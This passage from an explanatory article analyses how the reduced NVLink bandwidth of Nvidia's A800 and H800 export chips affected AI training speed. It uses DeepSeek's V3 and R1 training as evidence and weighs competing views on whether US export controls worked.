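- In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few consecutive layers of the model, which are the stages of its calculation, and passes its results to the next chip. This moves little data, but chips sit idle while the pipeline fills and empties.
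- In tensor parallelism, several chips share each large multiplication. They have to combine their partial results inside every layer before they can go on.
- Expert parallelism suits models made up partly of many smaller networks, or experts, only a few of which process any given token (a word or part of a word). The experts sit on different chips, so tokens travel to them and back in almost every layer.

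Tensor parallelism depends most on NVLink. It moves a lot of data, often while the chips have no other computation to run, so developers usually keep it within one server. A slower NVLink has little effect on data and pipeline parallelism if they run between servers. Expert parallelism uses both NVLink and the links between servers when the experts are spread across several servers.

### The arithmetic of a slower link

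The example below is an illustration with assumed shares, not a measurement. Let f be the share of a training step that full-speed chips spend on NVLink traffic without computing. A slower NVLink stretches this share by the ratio of the old speed to the new one and leaves the rest of the step unchanged:

new step time ÷ old step time = 1 + f × (old speed ÷ new speed − 1)

The part in brackets is 0.5 for the A800, whose NVLink bandwidth fell from 600 to 400 GB/s, and 1.25 for the H800 module, whose bandwidth fell from 900 to 400 GB/s.

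| Share of the step spent waiting on NVLink (f) | Longer step on the A800 | Longer step on the H800 module |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 15% | 37.5% |

The H800 card lost only as much as the A800, because the H100 card's NVLink also ran at 600 GB/s.

Traffic sent while the chips are computing does not count towards f. Suppose an H100 needs 10 seconds of computing and 4 seconds of NVLink traffic for one step. On an H800 the traffic takes 9 seconds. If the computing and the traffic happen one after the other, the step takes 14 seconds on the H100 and 19 on the H800, or 36 per cent longer. If they happen at the same time, the step takes 10 seconds on either chip, because even 9 seconds of traffic fits within the computing time.

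Overlapping communication with computation can fully hide the slower links only if the communication takes no longer than the computation. If a training step has 10 seconds of computation and 5 seconds of traffic on the H100, the same traffic would take 11.25 seconds on the H800, so even a perfectly overlapped step would be 12.5 per cent longer.

### Estimates and measurements

The best-known estimate comes from a May 2023 Reuters story, which The Financial Express carried as *China's AI industry barely slowed by US chip export rules* (2023). Industry experts told Reuters that the H800 would probably take 10 to 30 per cent longer than Nvidia's fastest chips on some AI tasks and could double some costs. Asia Financial carried a longer version of the story, in which Naveen Rao, who ran a start-up called MosaicML that helped customers train models on limited hardware, gives the same range for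 the slowdown of a whole system. He expected programmers to find ways around the limit for "like 10 years".

Under the formula, a slowdown of 10 to 30 per cent on the H800 module means that H100s would spend 8 to 24 per cent of each step waiting on NVLink, which is plausible for a job that uses a lot of tensor parallelism. For the time to double, H100s would have to spend 80 per cent of each step waiting, which few developers would accept. The doubled cost seems to come from an anonymous source who was arguing that Alibaba or Baidu could afford to spend $20 million on a training run instead of $10 million, so it is better read as a point about budgets than as an estimate of the chip's speed.

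These were also forecasts, since Nvidia had not yet shipped the H800 in high volumes. Tencent expected systems with H800s to cut the training time of its largest model from 11 days to four. This compares the H800 with Tencent's existing systems, not with the H100. If those systems had as many A100s or A800s as the new ones had H800s, Tencent expected training to be 2.75 times as fast with just over three times the computing power. It would then have kept most of the benefit of the newer chip despite the slower links.

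Nobody seems to have published a test of the same training job on H800s and H100s. *FLUX* (2024) presents software that overlaps tensor-parallel traffic with computing. In one set of tests, the software hid 37 to 93 per cent of the communication time on H800s and 36 to 96 per cent on A100s with full-speed NVLink. In another set, overlap increased the time lost on H800s. These tests covered single operations rather than whole training runs, but they suggest that the penalty on an H800 varied widely with the job and the software.

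Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, predicted in 2023 that the gap between Chinese and American chips would "grow quickly over time". BIS replaced its limit before this could be tested on any chip, but the formula suggests the gap would have grown if the limit had stayed. The next generation of NVLink runs at 1,800 GB/s, according to the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. Cutting that to 400 GB/s would lengthen a step by 35 per cent where f is 10 per cent, almost three times the H800's penalty.

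Cade Daniel, an engineer at the software company Anyscale, expected the opposite. He told Reuters that the restriction would have mattered more if models had kept growing, but that developers were now trying to shrink them. Both forecasts were partly right about DeepSeek's V3, which has almost four times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses only a small fraction of them at a time.

### How DeepSeek trained V3

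DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, and its papers are the most detailed public account of training on H800s. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s and reported that it performed comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best American models.

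The training took 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). The main stage took 2.664 million of these and lasted just under two months. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. That figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes staff, data and infrastructure, as the policy researchers Heim and Huang pointed out in the newsletter ChinaTalk.

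At these prices, DeepSeek could have afforded even a large slowdown. If the slower links had made its training run 37.5 per cent longer, using H100s at the same rental price would have saved it about $1.5 million.

V3 depends heavily on expert parallelism. Most of its layers have 256 experts to choose from, which DeepSeek placed on 64 GPUs in eight servers, and each token goes to eight of them. Communication took about as long as computing, so doing one after the other would have roughly doubled the length of a step. DeepSeek's engineers reduced or hid this traffic in several ways:

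- They avoided tensor parallelism during training. To fit the model into memory without it, they recomputed some intermediate results instead of storing them.
- They wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that feeds text into the pipeline from both ends. While the chips compute on one batch, the data for another is moving. DualPipe hides nearly all of the expert traffic but has to keep two copies of the parameters.
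- They let each token go to at most four servers. A token crosses InfiniBand once for each server, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips inside.
- They sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halved the data on the outward trip. The results came back at 16 bits to preserve accuracy.
- They set aside 20 of the H800's 132 processing units to manage communication, so 15 per cent of the units were not available for the model's calculations.

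Of these, only the decision to avoid tensor parallelism is clearly a response to the NVLink cut. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* attributes it to limited NVLink bandwidth, although the technical report also calls tensor parallelism "costly" and stresses the memory savings that made it unnecessary.

The other measures deal mainly with traffic between servers, where InfiniBand was the bottleneck. The H800's NVLink had capacity to spare. In the time InfiniBand takes to deliver a token to a server, NVLink can pass it on to an average of 3.2 experts, but a token that uses eight experts across four servers needs an average of only two per server. DeepSeek calculated that it could have used up to 13 experts per token without increasing communication time. Engineers with H100s and the same InfiniBand cards would have had most of the same reasons to write DualPipe and limit each token to four servers.

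DeepSeek's timings also suggest a modest loss. A training step took 19.9 seconds, and the chips were idle in the pipeline for about 2.1 seconds of that. With faster NVLink, DeepSeek might have recovered part of this time by using some tensor parallelism and a shorter pipeline. The slower links therefore probably took up no more than 10 per cent of V3's running time, the bottom of Rao's range. The paper also reports that the chips reached about 44 per cent of their peak speed, but this figure does not help to measure the loss because it is based on the 16-bit peak. V3 did most of its multiplication at 8 bits, which the chip can do twice as fast.

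### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek also used H800s to turn V3 into R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature*. The model writes many answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and training reinforces the correct ones. The *Nature* article puts the costs in a supplement, but another version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists them.

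DeepSeek used 512 H800s to train R1. R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, took 101,000 GPU-hours, R1 itself took 41,000, and preparing example answers took 5,000. The total of 147,000 GPU-hours would cost $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. These hours are in addition to those used to train V3, and equal about 5 per cent of them. The total excludes preparatory experiments with a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on A100s.

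R1 provides weaker evidence than V3 about the effect of slower NVLink. Training R1 required the chips to generate a huge amount of text, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* identifies the network between servers as the limit on generation speed. Under ideal conditions, 50 GB/s InfiniBand cards would allow V3 to generate 67 tokens per second in each reply. An H100 cluster with the same cards would have had the same limit. A newer Nvidia system that connects 72 GPUs by NVLink would in theory allow about 1,200 tokens per second.

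### Rival readings of DeepSeek's success

Heim and Huang conclude that the 2022 rule restricted very little. They write that the H800 performed similarly to the H100 for DeepSeek's workloads, and that real restrictions on AI chips started only in October 2023. BIS had reached a similar view, calling such chips "nearly comparable" for training. The spare NVLink capacity supports this conclusion for V3.

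The V3 result may not hold for other models, because DeepSeek chose a design that made light use of NVLink. A company that trained a model without a mixture-of-experts design and relied on tensor parallelism could have lost considerably more training speed. DeepSeek's success also doesn't show how many other companies struggled with H800s, and any that did had little reason to publish the details. DeepSeek did not train the same model on H100s, so the comparison with the faster chip is based on calculation.

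Ben Thompson, writing in Stratechery on 27 January 2025, argued that the limit had seriously constrained DeepSeek. Thompson wrote that its design decisions "only make sense if you are constrained to the H800", and that with H100s DeepSeek would probably have used a larger cluster and far fewer optimisations. This goes too far, because most of the decisions reduced the load on InfiniBand, which the rule had not slowed. Thompson also describes the H800 as short of memory bandwidth, but Nvidia had slowed the links between chips, not the memory.

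Thompson is right, however, that the work was hard. DeepSeek's engineers wrote part of their communication software in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia chips, and the figure in GPU-hours doesn't include their time. They would have needed to do some of this work on H100s too. Most of it also had to be done only once, since DeepSeek published its methods and released its expert-parallel communication software for anyone to use.

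Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls "may actually be accelerating" China's progress by pushing its engineers to use computing power more efficiently. This is doubtful for the A800 and H800, because any developer benefits from cheaper training and the slower NVLink accounts for only a small part of what DeepSeek did.

Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay, that the number of chips matters most. Amodei runs Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, and supports stricter controls. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, so V3's low cost was roughly in line with that trend. In his view, the controls had not failed, and they were not the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations. Their purpose was to keep China from getting the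 millions of chips that he expected the most powerful AI to need in 2026 or 2027, and a few tens of thousands of chips would not defeat that purpose.

Amodei cites a report that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, a mix of H100s, H800s and the later H20s. Heim and Huang describe all 50,000 as H800s, which is probably a simplification. If the total is right, DeepSeek trained V3 on about 4 per cent of its chips and had many others for experiments and serving users. A stock of 50,000 is hard to reconcile with *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, which says that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited the cluster to just over two thousand GPUs, on a network design that could connect 16,384. DeepSeek may have held more chips elsewhere, or built up its stock later.

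Either way, more chips would have helped DeepSeek much more than faster links. Filling that network would have given it eight times the computing power, while replacing its H800s with H100s would have shortened the training run by perhaps a tenth. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said the company's problem had never been funding but "the embargo on high-end chips". He said DeepSeek needed four times the computing power for comparable results, but he attributed a factor of two to less efficient use of data, so the fourfold figure does not measure the effect of the chips.

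The 2022 rule did not limit how many A800s and H800s China could buy. If the number of chips matters most, the rule's main weakness was that it let Chinese companies buy good training chips in bulk for almost a year after the A800 appeared. This fits Amodei's account, in which the H800 was a loophole that the government later closed and DeepSeek's H800s probably shipped before the ban.

The replies to Amodei mostly concern other parts of the essay. Wolf, in *Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face on Dario's "On DeepSeek and Export Controls"*, objected that the essay relied on unpublished internal tests to argue that American models were still well ahead. This objection weakens Amodei's claim about the size of the American lead, but not the argument about chip numbers. A Chinese AI engineer, in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, accepted that controls might affect the pace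 of AI development but denied that they could stop its spread. Amodei could accept most of this, because the essay defends controls as a way to gain a lead, even a temporary one.

Enforcement is a more serious problem for Amodei's argument. He reasoned that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but hardly $10 billion, and that a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. But Technopolis News reported signs that the developers of leading Chinese models used banned Nvidia chips, which suggests that they have found ways around the controls. The report does not establish how many of these chips the developers used, or whether they smuggled them in or rented them abroad.
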